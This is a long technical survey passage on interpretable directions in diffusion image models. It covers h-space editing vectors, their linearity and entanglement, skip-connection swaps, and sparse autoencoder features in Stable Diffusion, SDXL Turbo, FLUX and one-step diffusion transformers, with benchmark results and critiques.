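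Another claim is that the shifts act linearly, so doubling the smile shift should strengthen the smile, and adding two shifts should produce both changes. Both predictions held in the paper's examples. A negative multiple of the smile shift also worked, although only the positive direction had been trained. Random shifts of the same size as the smile shift left faces realistic and mostly unchanged. Random shifts three times that size produced various visible changes, but the faces stayed realistic.

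The claimed consistency across steps means that one vector, averaged over pictures and all the edited steps, can replace the separate shift for each step. This mostly worked for smiles, with slight differences in details such as hair. It was less exact for changes that take a face outside the training data, such as giving it a Pixar style. The shift for each step also differed more from the average as denoising went on.

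These tests rely on example pictures, but some other evidence is stronger. Kwon and colleagues trained the same edits at other layers of the U-Net. Edits at the first six layers made hardly any visible change, those at the layers on either side of the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and those at most later layers caused severe artefacts. In a survey, 80 people compared the h-space edits with those from DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each edit. They preferred the h-space edits in 95% of comparisons for ordinary changes to faces and in 63% for changes outside the training data. An independent replication, *asyrp extension*, reproduced the edits and their linearity, but not the scores for how well the change in the picture matches the change in the text. Its scores were higher than the originals for three edits and lower for two.

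The models in these experiments had no text input, so the joint representation of text and image that Dombrowski and colleagues attributed to large batches cannot explain why the models' h-space is orderly. This does not refute that claim, which was about attention maps, but one kind of interpretable structure evidently appears without captions.

### Finding directions without naming them first

Kwon and colleagues had to choose an attribute, such as a smile, before finding its direction. Other methods search for whatever directions the model has and name them afterwards.

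Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Haas and colleagues generated many faces, saved the bottleneck activations at every step and ran this analysis separately for each step. Joining the first components from all steps gives one editing direction, and joining the second components gives another. Several of the leading directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length made only minor changes, and ruined the picture at larger strengths.

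These components describe differences between faces in general, so they tend to miss small local changes such as closed eyes. For those, Haas and colleagues analysed one picture at a time. They asked which small shifts in $h_t$ change the predicted noise most. For a small shift $v$, the change is roughly $J_tv$, where

$$J_t=\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output number responds to each activation. The unit vectors with the largest effect are its top right singular vectors.

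For this face model, the full table would have about 6.4 billion entries, but power iteration can find the leading vectors without storing the table. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $J_t^TJ_t$, rescaling it each time. For example, if a Jacobian triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, $J^TJ$ multiplies the first coordinate by nine. Without rescaling, the vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(9,1)$ and then $(81,1)$, quickly lining up with the first coordinate, which the Jacobian stretches most.

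Moving along the resulting directions opened and closed eyes or raised eyebrows, with similar effects on other faces. A mask can restrict the search to one region, such as the mouth.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, applied the same mathematics to the first half of the U-Net. Their Jacobian $J_x=\partial h/\partial x$ describes how the bottleneck responds to small changes in the noisy picture. They measure the size of such a change $v$ by how far it moves the bottleneck activation:

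$$\lVert v\rVert_{pb}^2=v^TJ_x^TJ_xv$$

This is the pullback metric. It carries the ordinary notion of distance in h-space back to the noisy pictures, where ordinary distance says little about meaning. Park and colleagues keep about 50 directions with the largest effect and edit the noisy picture itself, once, at a single step. Adding $v$ directly sometimes left noise in the result, so they pass it through the network first:

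$$\tilde x=x+\gamma\,[\epsilon_\theta(x+v)-\epsilon_\theta(x)]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength.

A direction found this way is specific to one picture. To reuse it on a second picture, they convert it to the corresponding direction in h-space, project that onto the second picture's leading directions, and convert the result back. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, an earlier version of the work, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) also looked for directions common to all pictures. The leading directions of 100 pure-noise samples matched across samples much better than chance, so averaging the closest matches gave global directions. At lower noise levels, a few directions no longer dominated, which makes such averages hard to define.

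A large effect isn't necessarily meaningful, and all of these methods still require someone to look at the edited images and decide what changed. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) addresses part of the problem by training two networks together. One shifts the bottleneck activations along one of several candidate directions by a random amount. The other, called the reconstructor, receives the images from before and after the shift and predicts its direction and strength. It can only succeed if the directions have visibly different effects, so training favours distinct directions, though a person might still have no word for some of them.

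### Labels, and removing a side effect

With labelled pictures, finding a direction takes only subtraction. Haas and colleagues ran an attribute classifier on generated faces and took those with the highest and lowest scores for, say, glasses. The direction is the average difference between their activations:

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(q_i^+-q_i^-\right)$$

Here $q_i^+$ is the activation for a face with glasses and $q_i^-$ the activation for one without. The formula also works on the starting noise, but for a smile it needed more than 200 examples there, compared with only a few in h-space. Another drawback of the starting noise is that a straight line between two typical noise vectors passes through atypical ones, because typical vectors all have nearly the same length and so lie near the surface of a sphere. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion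 Models* (2024) reports that attributes remain mixed together even along a curved path that stays on the sphere.

Labels do not guarantee a clean direction either. If most people with glasses in the training data are old, the glasses direction will also contain age. Haas and colleagues remove the unwanted part by projection:

$$v_{1\perp2}=v_1-\frac{\langle v_1,v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2$$

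In two dimensions, let the glasses direction be $v_1=(3,1)$ and the age direction be $v_2=(1,1)$. Their inner product is $3+1=4$ and the squared length of $v_2$ is 2, so the formula subtracts $(4/2)v_2=(2,2)$ from $v_1$ and leaves $(1,-1)$. The result is at right angles to the age direction, since $1\times1+(-1)\times1=0$, and is less than half as long as $v_1$, because most of $v_1$ lay along the age direction.

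A direction at right angles to the *estimated* age direction can still change age. Suppose only the second coordinate affects how old the face looks. Then moving along $(1,-1)$ makes the person younger as it adds the glasses, so the projection has overcorrected.

Haas and colleagues tested the method on five attributes, editing 100 random faces and repeating the experiment ten times. They used CLIP to score how much each attribute changed. The table compares the intended change with the largest unintended one.

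| Edit | Intended change, original | Largest side effect, original | Intended change, projected | Largest side effect, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | age, 0.68 | 0.38 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | age, 0.58 | 0.39 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | smile, 0.13 |

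For three of the five original directions, the largest side effect was bigger than the intended change. After projection, the intended change was bigger in all three cases, though only barely for glasses. The glasses edit changed age and gender less, but its effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. The age edit still affected glasses almost as much as before. CLIP may add some entanglement of its own, since it also learned from pictures in which these attributes occur together.

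Some of this entanglement comes from the training data, so it can appear even when the activation space is linear and consistent. Park and colleagues found a direction that added a beard and also turned a woman into a man. Training sets of faces contain very few women with beards, so an edit that adds a beard and stays close to the training data has to change the gender too. But the source of the side effect makes little difference to someone trying to predict what an edit will do.

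### From faces to text-to-image models

Photographs of faces are unusually easy to edit this way because the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place. The same cells of the 8 × 8 grid cover the mouth in every picture, so a fixed shift to those cells can produce a smile. Photographs of streets have no such regularity. When Haas and colleagues applied their unsupervised methods to models that generate churches and bedrooms, the directions were harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues also tried a model trained on ImageNet, whose photographs cover many kinds of object. They could edit its pictures, but the activations did not form one group per object. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange had different activations, so the researchers had to collect similar pictures before they could learn a direction.

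They left Stable Diffusion to later research and warned that its bottleneck might have a different meaning. Park and colleagues applied their method to Stable Diffusion and obtained recognisable edits, but some directions changed the image abruptly instead of gradually. They also found that the directions depend on the prompt. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions they displayed made the picture more like a lion, while those found with an empty prompt made other changes.

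To measure this effect, they compared the sets of leading directions using the angles between them. If $\theta_k$ are the principal angles between two such sets, the distance is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k\theta_k^2}$$

which is zero when both sets span the same space. For 50 captions, more similar captions gave more similar sets of directions, especially early in denoising. After about 30% of the steps, the sets for different captions started to converge, so the prompt had less influence on the directions in the later steps.

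The noise level also affects what a direction changes. Early directions change broad properties such as age or species, while later ones change details such as the colour of a dog's nose. Different pictures also have less in common as the noise disappears. Park and colleagues could reliably transfer a direction from one picture to another at the first step, but not after 40% of the steps. The leading directions changed more from step to step in a model trained on ImageNet than in one trained on faces. These findings do not necessarily contradict the single smile vector that worked at every edited step. A smile vector may keep working after other directions have become stronger than it, and Kwon and colleagues applied theirs only in the first half of denoising.

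When the model accepts prompts, it can supply its own training examples. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*. They generate pictures from a prompt that names a concept, such as "a female doctor", then remove the concept from the prompt and freeze the model. The only thing left to train is a vector $d$ in h-space, which has to make up for the missing word:

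$$\min_d\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c';\,h_t+d)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $c'$ is the shortened prompt, "a doctor", and $z_t$ is a noisy version of a picture made with the full prompt. If $d$ helps the network remove the noise from pictures of female doctors, it must carry some of the information that "female" did. It may also carry other information. For example, if the model's female doctors are younger than its doctors in general, reducing the error will make $d$ encode youth too.

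Training a separate vector for each of hundreds of concepts is slow. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) instead runs the model on a prompt and records the bottleneck activation. This works poorly in ordinary Stable Diffusion because the raw activations are noisy and depend heavily on the denoising step. *SCALEX* therefore adds a small set of extra weights that turns Stable Diffusion into a latent consistency model, a distilled version that predicts the finished picture in one step, and takes the activation from that step.

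They used the vectors to look for gender bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For a profession, let $h_0$ be the vector for "a doctor", $h_f$ the one for "a female doctor" and $h_m$ the one for "a male doctor". The measure is the difference between two cosine distances:

$$\Delta=d(h_f,h_0)-d(h_m,h_0)$$

If the distances were 0.30 and 0.20, $\Delta$ would be 0.10, and the model's default doctor would be closer to the male one. Chefs, construction workers and police officers were clearly closer to male, while teachers were more balanced. The results hardly depended on the wording, as scores with "man" and "woman" correlated with the original scores at 0.92, and scores with "Mr." and "Ms." at 0.72. The neutral prompt also produced the fewest pictures of women for the professions closest to male.

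This makes the vectors useful for comparing concepts, but a distance between two activations does not show that adding one of them will change a picture as intended. Zeng and colleagues tested this by averaging the vectors for concepts such as "curly hair" and adding them to new pictures, which took on the property in their examples. Both Zeng and colleagues and Li, Shen and colleagues found usable vectors in Stable Diffusion's h-space only after training or distillation; the raw activations are less orderly.

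### Information outside the bottleneck

A U-Net's skip connections carry information past h-space. When Haas and colleagues swapped all the bottleneck activations between two generated faces, high-level features such as gender swapped too, but the backgrounds did not. H-space therefore holds much of what people notice about a face but doesn't determine the whole image. *Training Free Content Injection* (2024) mixed one image's bottleneck activations into another's and found that raising the ratio above 0.6 hardly changed the content any further but increased distortions.

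The same h-space swap had an "almost imperceptible effect" in Stable Diffusion. In *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) tested it on pictures of an elephant and a zebra generated from the same starting noise. They then divided the skip connections into four groups by depth and swapped one group at a time. Swapping the second-deepest group gave the zebra picture the elephant's outline and the savannah behind it, but kept the zebra's stripes and colours. Swapping the deepest group had little effect, the third caused random distortions, and the shallowest blended the two pictures like a double exposure.

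Schaerf and colleagues also swapped the second group during only part of the process. The first half of the steps determined the foreground content, and the second half determined the background. A vector meant to change only the main object may therefore have different effects depending on when it is applied.

This weakens the case that Stable Diffusion represents meaning mainly in h-space, but it does not contradict the successful edits there. A swap replaces one naturally occurring activation with another, whereas a trained vector can be larger than the natural differences between activations, and training selects it for its effect on the output. Together, the two experiments suggest that Stable Diffusion's bottleneck can control a picture's content, even if ordinary differences between pictures are mostly stored elsewhere.

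Schaerf swapped activations layer by layer, at every denoising step. In almost all the models, some layers mainly set the structure, others the content, and others the surface details and colours, but the positions of these layers varied between models. The most important layers were late in the shrinking half of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, at the bottleneck and just after it in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the enlarging half of Kandinsky, another text-to-image model. The content layers came before the surface layers in most models, but after them in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

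The bottleneck thus has the same position in each U-Net but not the same function. An edit that fails in one model's h-space might work a few layers away, and comparing h-space across models can make one look less interpretable only because it stores content in other layers. A fair comparison of two training runs would require searching all the layers of both models.

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, but the basic edit $h+\lambda d$ can be applied to the activations of any layer. Park and colleagues (2023) left open whether straight lines and distances are as meaningful there as in h-space, and evidence that they are is still missing. Schaerf found the same division between structure, content and surface in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, so their layers specialise too. *FluxSpace* (Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, 2024) finds editing directions in FLUX. It computes an attention layer's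 output for the text of the edit, removes the part parallel to the output for the original prompt, and adds the rest to the picture's activations. This is the same projection as in the glasses example. Because the method computes a new vector for each picture and step, its success does not show that one fixed vector would work for every picture. Sparse autoencoders do provide fixed directions, because each feature in their dictionary has its own vector.

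## Sparse autoencoders: breaking activations into named features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of such vectors at once, without anyone first choosing an attribute to edit. Researchers train this small network on the recorded activations of a frozen image model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features and hope that each one stands for something a person can name.

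The method is based on an idea called superposition. A layer with 1,280 numbers per image location can have at most 1,280 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent many more concepts if their directions overlap slightly and only a few concepts are present at once. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated concepts, and an SAE tries to recover a separate direction for each one.

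### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

An SAE has an encoder, which computes a coefficient $s_i$ for every feature, and a decoder, which adds the features up:

$$s=\phi\big(W_{enc}(h-b)+b_{enc}\big),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_i s_i f_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, $b$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned offsets, and $f_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. The rule $\phi$ sets most coefficients to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, usually plus a second term. Three choices of $\phi$ are common. Below, $p_i$ is the encoder's value for feature $i$ before $\phi$ is applied.

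| Rule | Coefficient $s_i$ | Second term in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | $p_i$ if positive, otherwise 0 | $\lambda$ × the sum of the coefficients |
| TopK | $p_i$ if positive and among the $k$ largest, otherwise 0 | often a term that revives unused features |
| JumpReLU | $p_i$ if above a learned threshold $\theta_i$, otherwise 0 | $\lambda$ × the number of active features |

Take an activation with three numbers, $h=(3,\,1.2,\,1.6)$, and a dictionary of four features: "fur" $(1,0,0)$, "stripes" $(0,0.6,0.8)$, "grass" $(0,1,0)$ and "sky" $(0,0,1)$. Set the offsets to zero and let the encoder take the inner product of $h$ with each feature. The values are 3 for fur, 2 for stripes, 1.2 for grass and 1.6 for sky. TopK with $k=2$ keeps fur and stripes, which rebuild the activation exactly:

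$$3\,(1,0,0)+2\,(0,0.6,0.8)=(3,\,1.2,\,1.6)$$

Fur, grass and sky, with coefficients of 3, 1.2 and 1.6, would also reconstruct the activation exactly. Reconstruction alone is therefore not enough to choose between a striped animal and a furry one against grass and sky. Sparsity favors the first description because it needs two features rather than three.

JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.8 gives the same result as TopK here. The L1 penalty makes every coefficient smaller. With $\lambda=0.4$, the loss for fur is $(3-s)^2+0.4s$, which is lowest at 2.8 instead of 3, and the coefficient for stripes drops from 2 to 1.8. An L1 encoder also has to learn negative offsets for grass and sky, which would otherwise stay active.

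Researchers call a feature dead if it never activates. A dead feature has no effect on the reconstruction, so ordinary training cannot improve it. The usual remedy with TopK is an extra loss term that trains the dead features to predict the remaining error, $h-\hat h$.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

Training doesn't label the features, so researchers name each one by running the image model on many prompts and collecting the images, or patches of images, where the feature's coefficient is highest. If these all show knitted wool, they call it the knitting feature. They then test it with the same edit as for any other direction, except that they add the feature's decoder direction to the activations only at chosen locations, and check whether wool appears.

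Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo. They generated images in one step from 1.5 million captions and recorded what four of the U-Net's transformer blocks added to the activations, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers. With ten features active at a time, the autoencoders explained between 59% and 74% of the variance.

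To check whether features are specific, they measured the CLIP similarity between pictures that strongly activated the same feature. The average was 0.70 to 0.76, depending on the block, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for single neurons and 0.57 for random pictures. Pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89. The gap between features and neurons was smallest at the bottleneck, 0.70 compared with 0.67.

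Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o name the features in one block. For each feature, they showed it pictures that did not activate the feature, a series with rising activation and the strongest examples, with inactive regions masked out. The names included "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". The researchers then gave the image model an empty prompt and turned on one feature, with every other feature in that block turned off. The similarity between the resulting picture and the feature's name was 0.19, nearly as high as for the pictures used to choose the name (0.21) and well above random pictures (0.12). GPT-4o had never seen the pictures generated this way, so the match is good evidence that these features help to produce what their names describe. The features were less reliable as detectors. For the 100 captions closest to a feature's name, the feature was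 active somewhere in 60% of the pictures, against 6% for the random baseline.

In the full SDXL model, classifier-free guidance complicates such edits. Suppose a feature changes the noise prediction by $\delta$, and the guidance scale is $w$. Adding the feature in both the prompted and unprompted runs changes the guided prediction by $(1-w)\delta+w\delta=\delta$, so guidance does not amplify the edit. Adding it only in the prompted run gives $w\delta$. Adding it there and subtracting it in the unprompted run gives $(2w-1)\delta$, or $9\delta$ at $w=5$. This fits what Surkov and colleagues saw with a tiger-texture feature. It had no visible effect when they added it to both runs, even at double strength, and worked best when they subtracted it from the unprompted run.

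Features had different effects in each of the four blocks. Those from the block in the shrinking half of the U-Net changed the composition. In the enlarging half, one block's features changed local details and the other's changed colour and texture. Features at the bottleneck had recognisable top pictures, but adding them changed the output only slightly. In Schaerf's swapping experiments, the most important layers of Stable Diffusion XL were at the bottleneck and just after it. The two results may be compatible, because a swap replaces a layer's whole activation, while these edits changed only what one block contributes.

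Surkov and colleagues also built a benchmark called RIEBench. It runs the model from the same starting noise on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny", then moves features from the first run into the second, within the outline of the animal. On about 300 prompt pairs in nine categories, SAE features brought the second picture closer to the first prompt than neurons did for the same amount of overall change. The only exception was deleting objects, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

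The other baseline transferred the whole difference in activations, with no SAE. Surkov and colleagues call it "highly effective", although the SAE edits did better for a given amount of change. As more features are transferred, the SAE edit approaches this baseline, apart from the reconstruction error. The dictionary has the advantage of allowing only part of the difference to be transferred.

### When layout and style become readable and editable

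SDXL Turbo finishes in one to four steps, which leaves little room to study how a picture develops. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) instead used the original 50-step Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps, at three places in the U-Net.

They named the features without language models, using an automatic pipeline that outlined and labelled the objects in 40,000 generated pictures. A feature received an object's label if its active region overlapped the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5. They then used these labels to predict where objects would appear, by averaging the word vectors of the active features' labels at each image location and comparing the result with a noun from the prompt.

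At the first step, the bottleneck features predicted the finished layout with a mean IoU of about 0.26, although the network's prediction of the clean picture still showed nothing recognisable. For rough comparison, a mask covering the whole image scored 0.20 in the DAAM experiments, which used different pictures. The layout predictions improved until about the middle of the process and then levelled off, partly because the automatic outlines were imperfect.

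Editing gives stronger evidence. Tinaz and colleagues took ten kinds of object and tried to confine each to one quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. In a second test, on 1,000 prompts, they added at every location a feature for a cartoon look, a beach or a painting. The last column gives LPIPS, which measures how different the edited picture looks from the original, where 0 means identical.

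| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter (chance 25%) | Style edit raised the CLIP score | Average rise | LPIPS of style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

The early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and the late ones changed only fine texture. The success rates for style overstate how well the edits worked, because any rise in the CLIP score counted as a success, and a useless edit might raise the score about half the time. The size of the rise is more informative, and it was about three times larger for middle edits than for early or late ones.

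In the layout column, the early edits used a strength setting of 4,000 and the middle ones 400, so the stages are not compared at equal strength. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the early edits need so much strength because the skip connections and the unprompted run carry the original layout past them. More strength would probably not have made the middle edits work, since they already distorted the picture without moving the objects.

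Because each step had its own dictionary, feature 1,722 at the first step has no fixed relation to feature 1,722 at the last. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained a single SAE on whole sequences of activations instead. The difficulty is that neighbouring steps resemble each other. At six evenly spaced steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a linear prediction from the previous recorded step already explained 67% of the variance. They therefore kept the first activation $a_0$ and replaced each later one by the part that this prediction misses:

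$$r_i=a_i-(W_i a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

Suppose something new enters at the third of the six steps, and each later activation keeps 90% of its value from the step before. Its raw values are 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous value from each leaves residuals of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A feature has to cover four steps to represent the raw values but only one to represent the residuals.

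Yeung and colleagues measured how much of each feature's effect fell on each transition between steps. With residuals, 64% of features had at least 60% of their effect on a single transition, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the raw sequences. However, using residuals made the reconstruction of the raw activations worse, with 47% of the variance explained instead of 58%.

They tested the timing by switching the prompt, for example from "cat" to "tiger", at one of four known steps, then checking when the five features that changed most are active. This gave the correct step in 60% of 1,160 cases, while the SAE trained on raw sequences stayed at chance (25%). Separate SAEs for each step let a trained classifier find the switch more accurately than the residual SAE did (63% against 45%), but they cannot follow one feature through time. In a diffusion transformer that generates pictures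 from class labels, the residual SAE also located a switch better than a shared dictionary that receives the timestep as an input. These experiments show when a feature acts but not what it means, and the five features were not enough to identify the kind of edit.

### Good reconstruction with few usable features

Dead features were a much bigger problem for SAEs trained on transformers than for those in the U-Net studies. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast 12-billion-parameter model. Their first dictionaries explained more than 60% of the variance, but more than 99% of the features were dead. Fewer than 1,000 remained, though those seemed interpretable.

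The dead features arose because a few dozen directions contained most of the variance in the activations, so an SAE could reduce its error by describing those directions and ignoring the rest. Shabalin and colleagues rotated the activations onto their principal components and divided each component by its standard deviation, a procedure called whitening. This gave low-variance directions as much weight in the error as high-variance ones, and the share of dead features fell below 30%.

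They compared SAEs with inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), another way of building a dictionary. ITDA has no trained encoder, and its features are real activations from the data. It adds an activation to the dictionary whenever the existing features reconstruct it poorly, and a search algorithm finds the coefficients. Building the dictionary takes minutes. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed the activations better than the SAEs did.

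To score interpretability, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash describe a feature from its top pictures, then decide which other pictures fitted the description. SAEs and ITDA scored about the same, and both beat neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. Manual inspection showed that ITDA features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. This difference matters for editing pictures, but the scores did not capture it, so similar scores do not mean the two dictionaries are equally useful.

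*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on dictionary quality. It trained 150 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two diffusion transformers that generate a picture in one step. The SAEs covered five layers, all three sparsity rules and five ways of preparing the input, and each had 18,432 features for activations of 1,152 numbers. One TopK dictionary on an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. To have enough evidence of what a feature means, Xu and colleagues required it to activate in at least 64 of 1,000 test pictures. Only 0.5% of a random sample of this dictionary's features did.

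The simplest remedy was to start training with the SAE's offset $b$ at the average activation instead of at zero. This increased the share of features in use in every comparison, from 20% to 86% for an L1 dictionary on the middle layer of SANA-Sprint. The image model was the same in both cases, so the number of features in use depends on the SAE's settings as well as on the model. Comparing feature counts between models trained with different batch sizes would therefore require identical SAE settings, and even those might favour the model whose activations suit them better.

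With this starting offset, the sparsity rule also affected how many sampled features had enough evidence, with a median share of 75% for TopK and 6% for JumpReLU. A typical feature's patches were about as similar to one another under TopK as under JumpReLU, so a few attractive features are a poor guide to the rest of the dictionary.

### Finding a feature from a description

Even a good dictionary presents a practical problem, which is finding the right feature among 18,432. RIEBench needs a second picture that already has the desired property, and written names require a language model to describe every feature. Xu and colleagues matched features to text through SigLIP 2, a network that, like CLIP, turns images and text into comparable vectors. For each feature $i$, they took the 64 patches that activated it most, at most one per picture, and averaged their SigLIP 2 vectors:

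$$v_i=\text{norm}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{64}a_{ij}\,E(P_{ij})\right)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is a patch, $E$ is the image encoder, $a_{ij}$ is how strongly the patch activated the feature, and "norm" rescales the result to length one. The method then matches a request such as "red dress" to the feature whose $v_i$ is closest to the vector for the text.

Direct matching often selects the feature for the object instead of the property. As a simplified example, let the vector for "red dress" be $(0.8,0.6)$, with the first coordinate for dresses and the second for redness. A dress feature at $(1,0)$ scores 0.8 and a redness feature at $(0,1)$ scores 0.6, so direct matching selects the dress feature, and the edit strengthens the dress instead of the redness. Contrastive matching first subtracts the vector for "dress", $(1,0)$, which leaves $(-0.2,0.6)$, or about $(-0.32,0.95)$ at length one. The redness feature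 now scores about 0.95 and the dress feature about $-0.32$, so contrastive matching selects the redness feature.

The edit adds the selected feature's direction to the activations inside the object's outline at every denoising step. A strength setting of 0.15 adds a vector whose length is 15% of the typical activation length.

The benchmark had 1,000 cases, with 100 target properties in ten contexts each. The properties covered colours, materials, patterns, local appearance such as curly hair, and states such as an open umbrella. In half the contexts the prompt did not mention the property, and in the other half it specified a competing one, such as a green dress when the target was red. Xu and colleagues used the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the target text as the main score, and also measured LPIPS outside the region.

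For comparison, they computed a direction using the answer itself. They ran the model on a prompt that named the target property, then subtracted the average activation in the original region from the average in the new region. The next table shows the middle-layer results with contrastive matching, with all values multiplied by 1,000.

| Edit | SANA-Sprint: target gain | SANA-Sprint: change outside | Nitro: target gain | Nitro: change outside |
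|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, same noise | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 |
| Direction from paired activations | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 |
| One SAE feature, best dictionary | 33.4 | 166 | 22.6 | 54–55 |
| One SAE feature, average of 15 dictionaries | 30.6 | 160 | 19.9 | 52 |

The best dictionary achieved 86% of the paired direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro, and the averages were 79% and 69%. With the same dictionaries, the best result on SANA-Sprint's slower teacher model was also 86%. On SANA-Sprint, the single feature produced a smaller gain than the paired direction and changed more of the surrounding picture. Contrastive matching beat direct matching in every dictionary, raising the average gain from 21.8 to 30.6 on SANA-Sprint but only from 17.9 to 19.9 on Nitro. Colours and patterns were easier to change than states and shapes.

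To measure these gains, Xu and colleagues generated the edit for each case at ten strengths and kept the one with the highest target score, a selection that can only raise the reported score. If a direction had no real effect and the score only fluctuated, independently at each strength, with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten would still show an average gain of about 1.5. The actual increase from selection must be smaller, because neighbouring strengths give similar pictures.

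The paired direction had the same choice of ten strengths, which makes the comparison fairer, but choosing the best strength still inflates both gains. If the true gains were 20 and 30 and this selection added 5 to each, the ratio would rise from 67% to 71%. SigLIP 2 also selected the feature, chose the strength and graded the result, so any quirk in its scoring helps the method at all three steps. The main comparison does not include a random direction with the same sweep, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from selection. The 86% is a fair estimate for a user who generates ten versions and lets SigLIP 2 pick, but one strength fixed in advance would probably do worse.

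A separate experiment on artistic styles had a better control. Xu and colleagues found the feature most associated with each of ten styles and reversed it whenever it was strongly active. In the best configurations that left other styles and objects mostly intact, a classifier no longer recognised the target style in 54% of pictures from SANA-Sprint and 44% from Nitro. Reversing a different style's feature did this in only 3.5% and 1.2% of pictures, respectively. Suppressing a style therefore depends on choosing the right feature, but even then it failed about half the time.

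### Objections from research on language models

Most criticism of SAEs comes from work on language models, where researchers have used them for longer. Some of it has direct support in diffusion models. For example, Xu and colleagues cite SAEBench, a set of language-model tests in which better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks, and their own dictionaries fit the same pattern.

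A feature may also respond to a concept without being able to produce it. Arad and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, separated these two properties in language models and found that steering improves when researchers select features by their effect on the output. In diffusion models, the bottleneck features of SDXL Turbo had clear top-activating pictures but weak effects on the output. Shabalin and colleagues found an anime feature in FLUX that worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but not with "A person". They suggest that a feature late in the network has little effect unless earlier layers have already built something related to it. A name based on top-activating pictures is therefore only a hypothesis about what the feature will do, and it may hold for only some prompts.

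Simple baselines are a more serious challenge to SAEs as editing tools. In AxBench, a language-model benchmark, prompting and other simple methods steered better than the SAE methods tested. The evidence from diffusion models is mixed. On RIEBench, SAE features beat the plain difference in activations in eight of nine categories, whereas in *D-Scope* the plain difference beat a single feature in both models. The setups also differed, since RIEBench let the SAE combine many features and use the second picture, while *D-Scope* allowed one feature and only a text description. When the second picture is available, an SAE may not be worth training just to make the edit. Its advantage is that one can inspect the parts of the edit and find them without that picture.

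Paulo and Belrose, cited by Xu and colleagues, reported that two SAEs trained on the same language-model activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. Surkov and colleagues mention earlier, preliminary results that suggested the opposite. The diffusion studies provide little evidence on this question because Xu and colleagues used one random start per dictionary and Yeung and colleagues trained one model per variant. In a comparison of training scale, if SAEs found different features in two denoisers trained with different batch sizes, the difference could come from the denoisers or from the SAEs' random starts. Separating the two would require training several SAEs per denoiser.

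Language-model features also fail to follow human categories because a general feature is sometimes inactive where a more specific one is active. Researchers call this absorption, and something similar may happen in Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Tinaz and colleagues predicted the outline of a church, the outline at the last step left out the doors and windows. They think more specific features had replaced the general one there. They also found features that respond only to a corner or edge of the picture, whatever it shows, and suspect that the SAE uses these to reach $k$ features when it cannot find $k$ meaningful ones.

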